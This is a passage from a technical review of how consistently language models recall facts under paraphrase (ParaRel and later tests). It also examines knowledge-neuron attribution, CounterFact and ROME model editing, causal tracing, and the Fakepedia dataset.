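| Penalty on the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Without masked-word training | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

The gains carried over to relations that the model had not trained on, so it learned something more general than the answers to three kinds of question. But the penalty accounts for only part of the gains. Masked-word training on the patterns alone produced 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained in Consistency and 3.6 of the 5.9 points gained in Consistent-Acc. It may have helped by making the model more familiar with short factual sentences. The last row, without masked-word training, shows the trivial solution. Consistency rose to 80.8% while Accuracy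 fell below 24.4%, the score for always giving the most common object on these 25 relations.

Elazar and colleagues also trained the more consistent model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but it did no better than ordinary BERT on either the original questions or paraphrases of them. SQuAD supplies a passage containing each answer, so more stable recall from memory may be of little use there.

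### Larger models and models that look things up

Hagström and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2023 on ParaRel*, their revision of the dataset. They removed the official-language relation and every fact whose subject occurred more than once in its relation. Some of these subjects shared a name, such as two different cars called Audi R8. Others had two answers, such as the SNES-CD console, which was attributed to both Sony and Nintendo. This left 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

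They tested four sizes of LLaMA, a left-to-right model, and took the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They also tested Atlas, which retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages related to the prompt and uses them to answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
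| LLaMA 13B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base, without retrieval | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-large | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

LLaMA 65B has about 200 times as many parameters as BERT-large and is far more accurate, but its Consistency is only 11 points higher. Within the LLaMA family, each doubling in size adds roughly one point. The 65B model answers three quarters of the base patterns correctly but gets only 43% of facts right under every wording, partly because some prompts are in awkward English.

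Atlas-base has only 330 million parameters, so retrieval raised consistency with far fewer parameters than increasing model size did. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Atlas and LLaMA were trained on different text. Atlas also wasn't trained to work without retrieved passages, which puts the version without retrieval at a disadvantage. Retrieval also changes what the score means for localisation, because Atlas may copy an answer from a passage when it would not have recalled that answer from its parameters.

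Retrieval also depends on wording, since two paraphrases of the same prompt led Atlas-base to retrieve sets of passages that overlapped by about half. To see how much this contributed to inconsistency, Hagström and colleagues gave the model the same relevant passages for every paraphrase, which raised consistency from 0.74 to 0.79. When the fixed passages were about a different subject, consistency fell to 0.61, and when they were random, it fell to 0.58. Fixing the passages therefore helped only when they were relevant, and even then the model's answers differed for about a fifth of the paraphrase pairs. The remaining disagreement must come from how the model processes the prompt and the passages together.

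### Newer models on other tests

More recent studies mostly use complete questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Their percentages can't be compared with ParaRel's because the studies differ in how the model answers, who wrote the paraphrases, which questions the researchers kept and what they count as a disagreement.

Multiple-choice tests restrict the answers even more than ParaRel does. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed. One differing answer is enough to make a question unstable, so the *Seinfeld* example would count as one unstable fact, whereas ParaRel would give it 50% Consistency. Some models in the study were very consistent but often had low accuracy, much like the baseline that always gives the most common object.

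Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote a paraphrase of every question, which gave three versions. Choi put each version to a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the options in eight different orders. A question entered the dataset only if this model answered one or two of the versions correctly in all eight orders, but not all three. The score, XParaCon, starts from a model's accuracy on each of the three versions, takes the standard deviation of these three numbers and averages it over all questions:

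XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

Each additional point means the average deviation has halved. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with 3.43, a deviation of about 0.09. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.19, a deviation of about 0.22. Larger versions of Llama did better, and extra training on comparing paraphrases raised the 8B model's score to 2.63.

The selection of questions distorts this ranking, because the set includes only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unstable. Mistral-7B-Instruct was less accurate (70% against 78%) but scored higher, at 2.66. XParaCon also shares a weakness with Consistency, since a model that is wrong under all three wordings has a deviation of zero and counts as perfectly stable.

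Testing free answers is closer to how people use current models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those whose meaning had changed. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning. The study reports the share of questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording, a close counterpart of Succ-Objs, and the share it answers correctly under every wording, a close counterpart of Consistent-Acc. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions.

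| Model and test | Original wording | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 answers about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one wording, but only a quarter under every wording. Average accuracy shows almost none of this instability. It falls only from 38.3% on the original questions to 37.4% across paraphrases, because newly correct answers nearly offset newly wrong ones.

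Faghih and colleagues label each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and count a disagreement when the labels differ. Two different wrong cities therefore count as agreement, though ParaRel would count them as a disagreement. A wrong answer followed by a refusal counts as a disagreement, which can't happen in ParaRel because models can't decline to answer. Qwen2.5 7B looks stable on SimpleQA, with differing labels on only 5% of questions, partly because it answers just 0.4% correctly and declines nearly all the rest. For GPT-4.1, the labels differ on about 30% of questions.

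Across the four tests overall, larger Qwen3 models were more stable, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The benefit of reasoning did not hold on SimpleQA, the test most like ParaRel in content. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B's answer to the original question differed in label from its most frequent answer across all wordings in 20.5% of cases, up from 15.0%. A plausible reason is that reasoning helps a model work out what a question asks but can't supply a fact it doesn't reliably recall.

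*Hallucination-R1* sets a harder test. It trains a language model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model into error, and uses them only on questions the other model first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a collection of short factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of these questions when given one such paraphrase, and on 26.0% for at least one of five paraphrases. The corresponding rates were 38.1% and 50.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 34.6% and 71.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The training selected for difficult wordings, so a typical user's rewording should cause fewer errors. The rates also depend on the judgments of another language model, DeepSeek-V3, about whether the meaning stayed the same. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, is clearly the most stable model in the comparison, but rewording still changes its answers to some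 questions it evidently can answer.

### Agreement as a sign that an answer is correct

The recent test closest to ParaRel in format is in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026), which examines whether agreement across wordings can measure confidence. It uses 7,731 Wikidata facts in 60 relations, with five patterns per relation and a fixed set of candidate answers. The dataset has no N-M relations, allows answers of several tokens and balances how often each answer occurs. The models range from BERT to Qwen3.5. Each model scores the complete sentence for every candidate, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", instead of filling a blank.

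Kissling and colleagues used agreement across patterns as a measure of a model's confidence, so if four of five patterns lead to the same answer, the model's confidence in it is 80%. They compared this confidence with whether the answer was right, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. BERT-large scored 0.310, worse than the constant, presumably because it often repeats the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.110. Averaging in the probability that the model assigned to its answer under each pattern improved the scores to 0.196 for BERT-large and 0.076 for Llama-3.1-8B. Kissling and colleagues conclude that agreement alone isn't enough to capture a model's confidence. That is fair for the older masked models, but for Llama-3.1-8B, agreement did better than the probability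 from a single pattern, which scored 0.130.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared agreement across paraphrases with two alternatives on 16 models. The first asks the identical question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words. The second puts a neutral sentence before the unchanged question, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about a particular EP. The paper measured how often each method gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing would achieve 50%. On SimpleQA, the neutral sentence reached 82%, repetition 79% and paraphrases 77%. Repetition did slightly better than paraphrasing on all six tests.

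This result makes experiments that sample answers at random harder to interpret. If a model's answers vary nearly as much when the same question is repeated, a difference between two paraphrases may have little to do with their wording. ParaRel avoids this problem because it always takes the highest-ranked candidate, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Faghih and colleagues also switched off random sampling, so they can attribute the differences they found to the change in wording.

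## How do several phrasings help to pick out a fact's neurons?

The consistency measure compares a model's answers under different wordings. To find knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues similarly compared a score for each feed-forward neuron across wordings. The version of their work published in 2022 changed some of the settings used in the 2021 preprint and covered many more facts.

### Scoring one neuron for one prompt

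The score should measure how much a neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. The gradient, the rate at which this probability changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, can miss that contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for the output, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Likewise, a neuron would get no credit if it had already raised the answer's probability as far as it could.

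Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual value. Dai and colleagues apply it to single neurons. Let w̄ be the neuron's activation for a given prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the activation is fixed at w. The attribution score is

Attr = w̄ · ∫ P′(αw̄) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where P′ is the gradient of P. As α grows from 0 to 1, the activation grows from zero to its actual value. Zero is a sensible baseline because a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the output of its feed-forward network.

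Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a real network, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a sum over 20 equal steps:

Attr ≈ (w̄ / 20) · Σ P′(k · w̄ / 20), summed over k = 1, 2, …, 20

In the example with the flat function, the 20 points lie at 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first nine points and 0 beyond x = 1. If the gradient at the corner also counts as 0, the sum gives 2/20 × 9 = 0.9, but the correct value is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly non-linear. Twenty steps is at the low end, which should be enough to identify the highest-scoring neurons, but the approximation error could change which ones just pass a threshold.

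The exact formula has a simple meaning. Since only one neuron changes, integrating the gradient gives the difference between the two endpoints:

Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

The score is therefore the amount by which the probability of "Showtime" falls when a researcher sets this one neuron to zero. This is an example of what Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, the property that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. Following the formula exactly would take 20 gradient calculations for each of thousands of neurons. Scaling all the neurons of a layer together takes much less computation, but then only the layer's total is exact, and a single neuron's score is an approximation.

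Dai and colleagues score neurons only at the position of the blank. If the model retrieves the TV network at the position of the word "Homeland" and attention then carries it to the blank, the neurons that retrieved it are not scored.

### Keeping the neurons that the wordings share

To remove neurons that score highly only because of a prompt's wording, Dai and colleagues add a refining step. The whole procedure for one fact is:

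1. Take several varied prompts that express the fact.
2. Calculate every neuron's attribution score for each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons that pass for more than p% of the prompts.

The last step relies on their hypothesis that sufficiently varied prompts for a fact share only the neurons that express it.

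An invented example shows how this works. It has five prompts about *Homeland* and five neurons whose roles we pretend to know:

| Neuron | originally aired on ___ | premiered on ___ | debuted on ___ | was first shown on ___ | ___ originally aired *Homeland* | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: links *Homeland* to Showtime | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 5 |
| B: favours any TV network | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 5 |
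| C: responds to "aired" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 2 |
| D: expects a name after "on" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 4 |
| E: links *Homeland* to Showtime, but only after "premiered" or "debuted" | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Score needed to pass | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.030 | |

With p at 70%, a neuron must pass for at least four of the five prompts, so A, B and D remain. As intended, the refining step removed C, which had the highest score under two prompts. But it also removed E, which carries the fact, and kept D, because four of the five prompts end in "on". Raising p to 80% would remove D. No value of p can separate A from B, since both pass for every prompt.

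Because the cut in step 3 depends on the highest score for the prompt, a strong neuron for vocabulary can also cause a neuron for the fact to be dropped. If A had scored 0.03 under "originally aired on", it would have been dropped for that prompt only because C scored 0.20.

The refining step therefore keeps neurons that respond to whatever the prompts have in common, which may not be the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* shows this by applying the same procedure to grammar in BERT. The prompts for each pair of a determiner and a noun, such as "those horses", came from 1,000 different sentences. The procedure picked out the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and a second neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". These neurons respond to grammatical number, and they remain after refining because every prompt for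 a given pair has the same number.

Comparing wordings of one fact also can't remove neurons that help with every fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the scoring method without the refining step to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a left-to-right model, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Neurons this general would probably still be selected no matter how many wordings of a fact were compared.

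Researchers still combine scores from several phrasings, though often for units other than neurons. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) released a tool that pools scores over rephrasings of the same fact, but the paper did not evaluate the pooling. The tool scores features that a separately trained network extracts from the model. Researchers moved to such features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

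### What the method found in BERT

Dai and colleagues tested BERT-base-cased, the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. They kept only relations with at least four patterns, so that the prompts for each fact would vary enough. This left 34 relations, with 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts.

The published version gives these 34 relations an average of 8.63 patterns, but that is the average for all 38. Without the four relations that have only two or three patterns, the average is between 9.3 and 9.4. The totals also give a figure higher than 8.63, at 9.14 prompts per fact. This differs slightly from the average per relation because some relations have more facts than others. The mistake doesn't affect the results.

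The procedure found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This placement fits Geva and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons in higher layers respond more to meaning. It may also result from scoring neurons only at the blank, because information about the subject has to reach that position before neurons there can use it.

Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts from different relations shared 0.09. The second number is encouraging because it suggests that few of the selected neurons in BERT are as general as the ones Balogh found in GPT-2 Small. The first is less encouraging, because it means that about three in ten of the neurons selected for *Homeland* would also be selected for another series. Some of these may, like B, favour TV networks in general. Others may be tied to a particular answer, since two series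 can share a network. The average doesn't show how many neurons are of each kind.

To find out whether the neurons affect the answer, Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero or doubled their activation. Their two versions report the following changes in the probability of the correct answer:

| | 2021 preprint | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed to pass | 0.3 of the highest | 0.2 of the highest |
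| Share of prompts needed (p) | 50% | Starts at 70%, then adjusted |
| Facts tested | 50 per relation | 27,738 in total |
| Knowledge neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Change after setting them to zero | −37.03% | −29.03% |
| Change after doubling them | +46.42% | +31.17% |

For comparison, the 2022 version also selected neurons by their activation alone. Setting these neurons to zero or doubling them changed the probability by only about 1%, so a neuron can be very active without much influence on the answer.

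The percentages are relative to the original probability. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may not change the model's top answer, and a probability of 0.010 to about 0.007, which hardly matters. Such small probabilities are probably common in the data, because the method can score neurons for a fact even when the model answers incorrectly. In the preprint, BERT's accuracy was 2.62% for place of birth and 1.09% for occupation.

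### Changing and erasing facts

If the neurons store a fact, changing them should change the model's answer. Dai and colleagues tested this by editing the value vectors, which knowledge neurons add to the network's output. They subtracted the model's word vector for the old object and added the one for the new object. In the preprint's examples, editing four neurons changed BERT's completion of "Steve Jobs works for" from Microsoft to Apple, and editing seven changed its completion of "CherryPy was written in" from English to Python. In the 2022 version's systematic test, 34.4% of updates succeeded.

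This is a notable result for a change to so few neurons, but it is weak evidence of where the old fact was stored. The edit writes the new answer directly into the output of neurons that are active at the blank, so a neuron could push the model toward "Apple" even if it had never stored anything about Steve Jobs.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. In the preprint, they found the neurons that belonged to at least five of a relation's facts and replaced those neurons' value vectors with the word vector for an unknown word. They then measured BERT's accuracy on the relation and its perplexity on prompts from other relations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

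| Erased relation | Neurons changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 123.1 → 131.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 142.0 → 144.7 |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 121.9 → 126.5 |
| Work location | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 135.7 → 154.2 |

The 2022 version also found that erasing a relation raises the model's perplexity on that relation. For citizenship and work location, accuracy falls substantially, with moderate damage elsewhere. For the other two relations, BERT's accuracy was very low even before the erasure. The method relies on neurons that several facts share, so its success is evidence that some neurons matter for a relation as a whole, not that each fact has its own neurons.

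### What the procedure builds into the result

Dai and colleagues adjusted p to get a small number of neurons per fact, so the average of 4.13 is not evidence that BERT keeps each fact in a handful of places. For each relation, they started at 70% and moved p up or down by five percentage points until the relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average, which guaranteed that the overall average would also fall in that range.

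*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* reports that before this adjustment, with p at 70%, the procedure found about 0.2 neurons per fact for one ParaRel relation and about 10.5 for another. Bringing the counts into the range of two to five required average final thresholds from 51.5% for one relation to 81.4% for another. The preprint kept p at 50% for every relation and found 5.99 neurons, which is above that range.

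It is still informative that any neurons remain. Suppose that 40 neurons pass the threshold for each prompt. If they were drawn at random from BERT-base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons, two prompts would share only 0.04 neurons on average (40 × 40 ÷ 36,864). The number of neurons that pass for most of a fact's prompts is far too large to be a coincidence, so the prompts must have something in common inside the model.

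But the result can't show that a fact's neurons are robust to rewording, because a knowledge neuron is defined as one that scores highly under most of the wordings. Any neuron that mattered under only a few of them, like E in the example, had already been removed. An independent test would select the neurons with some of a relation's patterns, such as six out of nine, and measure their effect with the rest.

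A similar problem affects the experiment that sets the neurons to zero. The attribution score already estimates how far the correct answer's probability falls without the neuron. Dai and colleagues selected neurons with high scores, set them to zero and found that the probability fell. This was almost guaranteed, at least if they measured the fall with the same ParaRel prompts they had used for selection. They probably did, since the preprint uses new texts only in a later experiment. The size of the fall is still informative, because the combined effect of several neurons need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Doubling the neurons' activations is a somewhat more independent test, since the score covers only activations between zero and the actual value.

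The open-source replication *knowledge-neurons*, which used the uncased version of BERT-base, has the same weakness. Its script *pararel_evaluate.py* tests the neurons on the prompts used to select them. According to a comment in the code, the test should use different prompts, but the original study's web texts had not been released. The replication's results are similar to the original ones, which shows that others can reproduce the procedure but doesn't resolve the circularity.

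There is better evidence that the neurons are specific to their fact. In the preprint, setting one fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer for an unrelated fact by only 0.39%, and doubling them lowered it by 0.15%. The selection rule did not guarantee this result, because Dai and colleagues had not used the unrelated fact to choose the neurons.

The replication found a slightly larger effect on unrelated facts. According to its README, the original may have taken these facts only from other relations, whereas the replication drew them at random from the whole collection. A random draw would rarely pick a fact from the same relation, so this could explain only a small difference. The replication also can't confirm the result for doubling on unrelated facts, because its script sets the neurons to zero in both tests and records the second set of suppression results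 as doubling.

If the original used only other relations, it did not make the harder comparison, which is with other facts of the same relation. The neurons for *Homeland* may have no effect on a question about a capital city but a large effect on one about the network of *Seinfeld*, as neuron B would.

### The test on web texts

Dai and colleagues recognised part of the circularity problem. The preprint calls it "somewhat unfair" to compare the neurons' activation on ParaRel prompts, since those prompts had identified them. They therefore built a second dataset, BINGREL, from sentences they found with the search engine Bing. These sentences vary much more than ParaRel's patterns, and nobody had used them to select neurons. The test compares a fact's knowledge neurons on three kinds of text:

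| Text | Blank | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the subject and the object | The object | 0.485 |
| Contains the subject, found without requiring the object | A random word | 0.019 |
| Randomly chosen prompts | Varies | −0.018 |

The neurons were much more active on texts with both names. This is the study's best evidence that the selected neurons aren't tied to ParaRel's exact sentences. It also rules out neurons that are equally active wherever the subject's name occurs, because the second group of texts contains that name too.

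The preprint's examples suggest that the relation matters too. The neurons for Azerbaijan and its capital had an average activation of 9.40 on "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan", with "Baku" left blank, but only 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan". Both sentences contain the same two names, so an association between the names alone would not explain the difference.

However, the neurons may be responding to particular words rather than to the fact. The two sentences that activated the Azerbaijan neurons most both contain "capital", and the two that activated them least do not. The strongest sentences for the composer Kurt Schwertsik's birthplace both contain "born", and those for the official language of the Solomon Islands both contain "official language". These words are also typical of ParaRel's patterns for these relations. Although the sentences were new,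 a neuron that responds to "capital" would still have been more active on the two that contain it.

The three groups also differ in what is missing. In the first group, the blank always stands for the fact's object, such as a city or a language, while in the second it can stand for any word, including "the" or "was". A neuron that becomes active when a sentence calls for a city would show a large difference between the two groups without storing anything about Azerbaijan. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 may be such a neuron. The preprint lists it as a knowledge neuron for both Azerbaijan's capital and Schwertsik's birthplace, Vienna. The two facts have different subjects, relations and objects, but both answers are cities.

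Activation also doesn't establish influence, since Dai and colleagues found in their own comparison that very active neurons can have almost no effect on the answer. The web texts show when the knowledge neurons become active, but not whether they are necessary for completing those sentences. Setting the neurons to zero on the BINGREL prompts would have tested that and avoided the circularity of the earlier experiment.

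The most useful missing control would keep the wording and change the fact. A researcher could compare the neurons for Baku on "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___" and "The capital of Georgia is ___". If they were equally active and equally important for both answers, they would belong to the relation or to the type of answer. The replication's to-do list includes a version of this control, which would add examples "expressing a different fact in the same way" when refining the neurons. Neuron A in the invented example would pass such a test, while B and D would fail. Some of the neurons that Dai and colleagues found would probably fail too, since two facts from the same relation share so many of them.

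## How was ParaRel adapted to left-to-right models and other languages?

Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons in BERT, a masked model, but most current language models work from left to right. Researchers had to drop many of ParaRel's patterns to use it with these models, and had to translate the patterns to study other languages. Most of these adaptations kept ParaRel's facts but relied less on comparing different wordings.

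### Patterns that end with the object

For a left-to-right model, the words before the object must contain both the subject and the relation. ParaRel's patterns for "capital of", where the object is the country, show which ones meet this condition:

| Pattern | Prompt for Rome | Before the blank |
|---|---|---|
| [X] is the capital of [Y] | Rome is the capital of ___ | Subject and relation |
| [X], the capital of [Y] | Rome, the capital of ___ | Subject and relation |
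| [X], that is the capital of [Y] | Rome, that is the capital of ___ | Subject and relation |
| [Y]'s capital is [X] | ___'s capital is Rome | Nothing |
| [Y]'s capital, [X] | ___'s capital, Rome | Nothing |

Six of the ten patterns remain, since each pattern has a second version with "capital city". All six end in "the capital of" or "the capital city of", and the model makes its prediction right after those words. These patterns lack the changes in word order, so for this relation, agreement across them is even weaker evidence than it was in BERT.

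Whether a pattern is usable depends on which of the two names is the object. ParaRel also has the reverse relation, where the country is the subject and the capital is the object. The pattern "[X]'s capital, [Y]" is usable for that relation because the capital comes last.

Another problem is that a pattern with the object in the middle may no longer express the relation once it is cut off at the blank. For example, one pattern that Elazar and colleagues list for place of birth, "[X] is a [Y]-born person", becomes "Adriaan Pauw is a".

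Researchers could keep all the patterns by comparing the probabilities of complete sentences, as Kissling and colleagues did in their study of confidence. For example, a left-to-right model can assign probabilities to "Italy's capital is Rome" and "Spain's capital is Rome". But each probability combines predictions at several positions, which makes it harder to trace where the model recalls the country. Localisation studies of left-to-right models therefore generally use prompts that stop just before the object.

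### Adding false answers to the facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used ParaRel to build CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's facts. Each of its 21,919 records starts from one ParaRel fact and gives it a false answer. The goal is to distinguish an edit that changes the fact from one that only makes the model repeat a sentence. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

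| Part of the record | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True fact | ParaRel | Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara |
| False target | Another object of the same relation in ParaRel | Glasgow |
| Rewriting prompt | One ParaRel pattern | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| Two paraphrase prompts | Other patterns of the relation | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| Ten neighbourhood prompts | Wikidata subjects with the same true object, in ParaRel's patterns | TRT Avaz is based in |
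| Generation prompts | Handwritten for each relation | The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including |

The neighbourhood prompts test for side effects, since a model edited to place one university in Glasgow should not also place a television channel there. The generation prompts test whether the new fact affects what the model writes when it isn't asked for the fact directly. For comparison, each record also includes Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the false target is true.

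CounterFact has an average of 645 records per relation, which implies 34 relations. It uses three wordings of each fact regardless of how many patterns the relation has, so relations with many patterns aren't tested more thoroughly than those with few.

The paraphrase score is the share of paraphrase prompts for which the edited model gives the false target a higher probability than the true object. Meng and colleagues calculate the score for the rewriting prompt in the same way. For the neighbourhood prompts they count the reverse, because there the true object should stay ahead. They report these results for GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 7,500 records:

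| Editing method | Rewriting prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in a middle feed-forward network so that the network's output for the subject's last token leads the model to predict the new object.

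The limited fine-tuning shows why a test needs paraphrases. It almost always succeeds on the prompt used for the edit, but on fewer than half of the rewordings. After it was used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote in one text that he worked on vaccines and in another that he discovered radium. Ordinary fine-tuning does much better on paraphrases but damages the model's answers to most of the neighbourhood prompts, so a high paraphrase score alone doesn't show that an edit changed only the intended fact.

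Editing knowledge neurons hardly changed the scores. However, Dai and colleagues had developed the method for BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran the open-source replication on GPT-2 XL with default settings. This version transferred poorly, but we can't tell from this result whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

The paraphrase score is also more lenient than ParaRel's Consistency. An edit would count as a success even if the edited model gave Glasgow a probability of 2%, Ankara 1% and London 30%. ROME does better than this minimum, with its false target leading the true object by an average of 62.7 percentage points on paraphrases. But the score compares a model's answers before and after an edit, and is weak evidence of whether the unedited model recalled the fact. Even without an edit, GPT-2 XL gives the false target a higher probability than the true object for 22.2% of the rewriting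 prompts.

In CounterFact, the requirement to put the object last can also make a prompt ambiguous. One record uses the prompt "What does Frank Jakobsen play? They play" with "pastoral", meant as a kind of music, as the false target. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes and novels. ParaRel's base pattern for genre, "[X] plays [Y] music", would have made the meaning clear, but a left-to-right model can't use "music" to fill the blank because the word comes after it.

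### Tracing recall from the subject to the answer

In the same paper, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for the internal vectors that carry a fact through the model. It runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and records every vector. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, so that the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that vector is the amount of probability that returns:

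Indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. To compare feed-forward networks with attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of each in ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve information about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the position where the model answers.

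Most knowledge neurons in BERT were in the top layers, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the tracing, because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank.

Meng and colleagues built their tracing prompts from CounterFact, which comes from ParaRel, rather than using ParaRel's prompts directly. They prompted GPT-2 XL with facts and patterns from CounterFact and generated continuations. If the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word, they kept all the text before the object as a candidate prompt. The 1,000 prompts are a random sample of these texts, so some may contain words that the model generated.

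The selection ensures that the model can produce the answer, but the analysis averages over different facts instead of comparing wordings of the same fact. It can therefore show that middle layers often matter, but not that the same layers matter for every wording of a question about *Homeland*.

The individual traces also suggest that some correct answers rely on clues in the subject's name. In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which may have led the model to guess a French city. In the prompt about who developed Windows Media Player, it was "Windows". Rewording the prompts would not expose either shortcut.

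### Memory against context

A model can also take an answer from its prompt, even if the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues built the Fakepedia dataset to distinguish these answers from ones recalled from training (*A Glitch in the Matrix?*, 2023). They started with 27,610 ParaRel facts, discarded every pattern that didn't end with the object, and kept only facts whose true object was GPT-2 XL's most probable next token. This left 5,327 facts, or 19%.

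For each fact, they chose four false objects of the same type, preferring those to which GPT-2 XL assigned the lowest probability. This produced 21,308 counterfactual triplets (a subject, a relation and a false object). GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote a paragraph presenting each triplet as true. In one example, the false claim is that Nintendo developed iOS 8. A model that reads this paragraph and completes "iOS 8 is developed by" with "Nintendo" has used the context, while one that answers "Apple" has probably relied on memory.

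Three annotators found that only 79% of a sample of the first paragraphs supported the false fact and not the true one. Automatic filtering raised this to 97% and left 6,090 paragraphs. A harder version leaves out the direct statement of the false fact. For example, a paragraph might say that Yahoo makes the Wii U's software and that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. The linking sentences are adapted from ParaRel's patterns.

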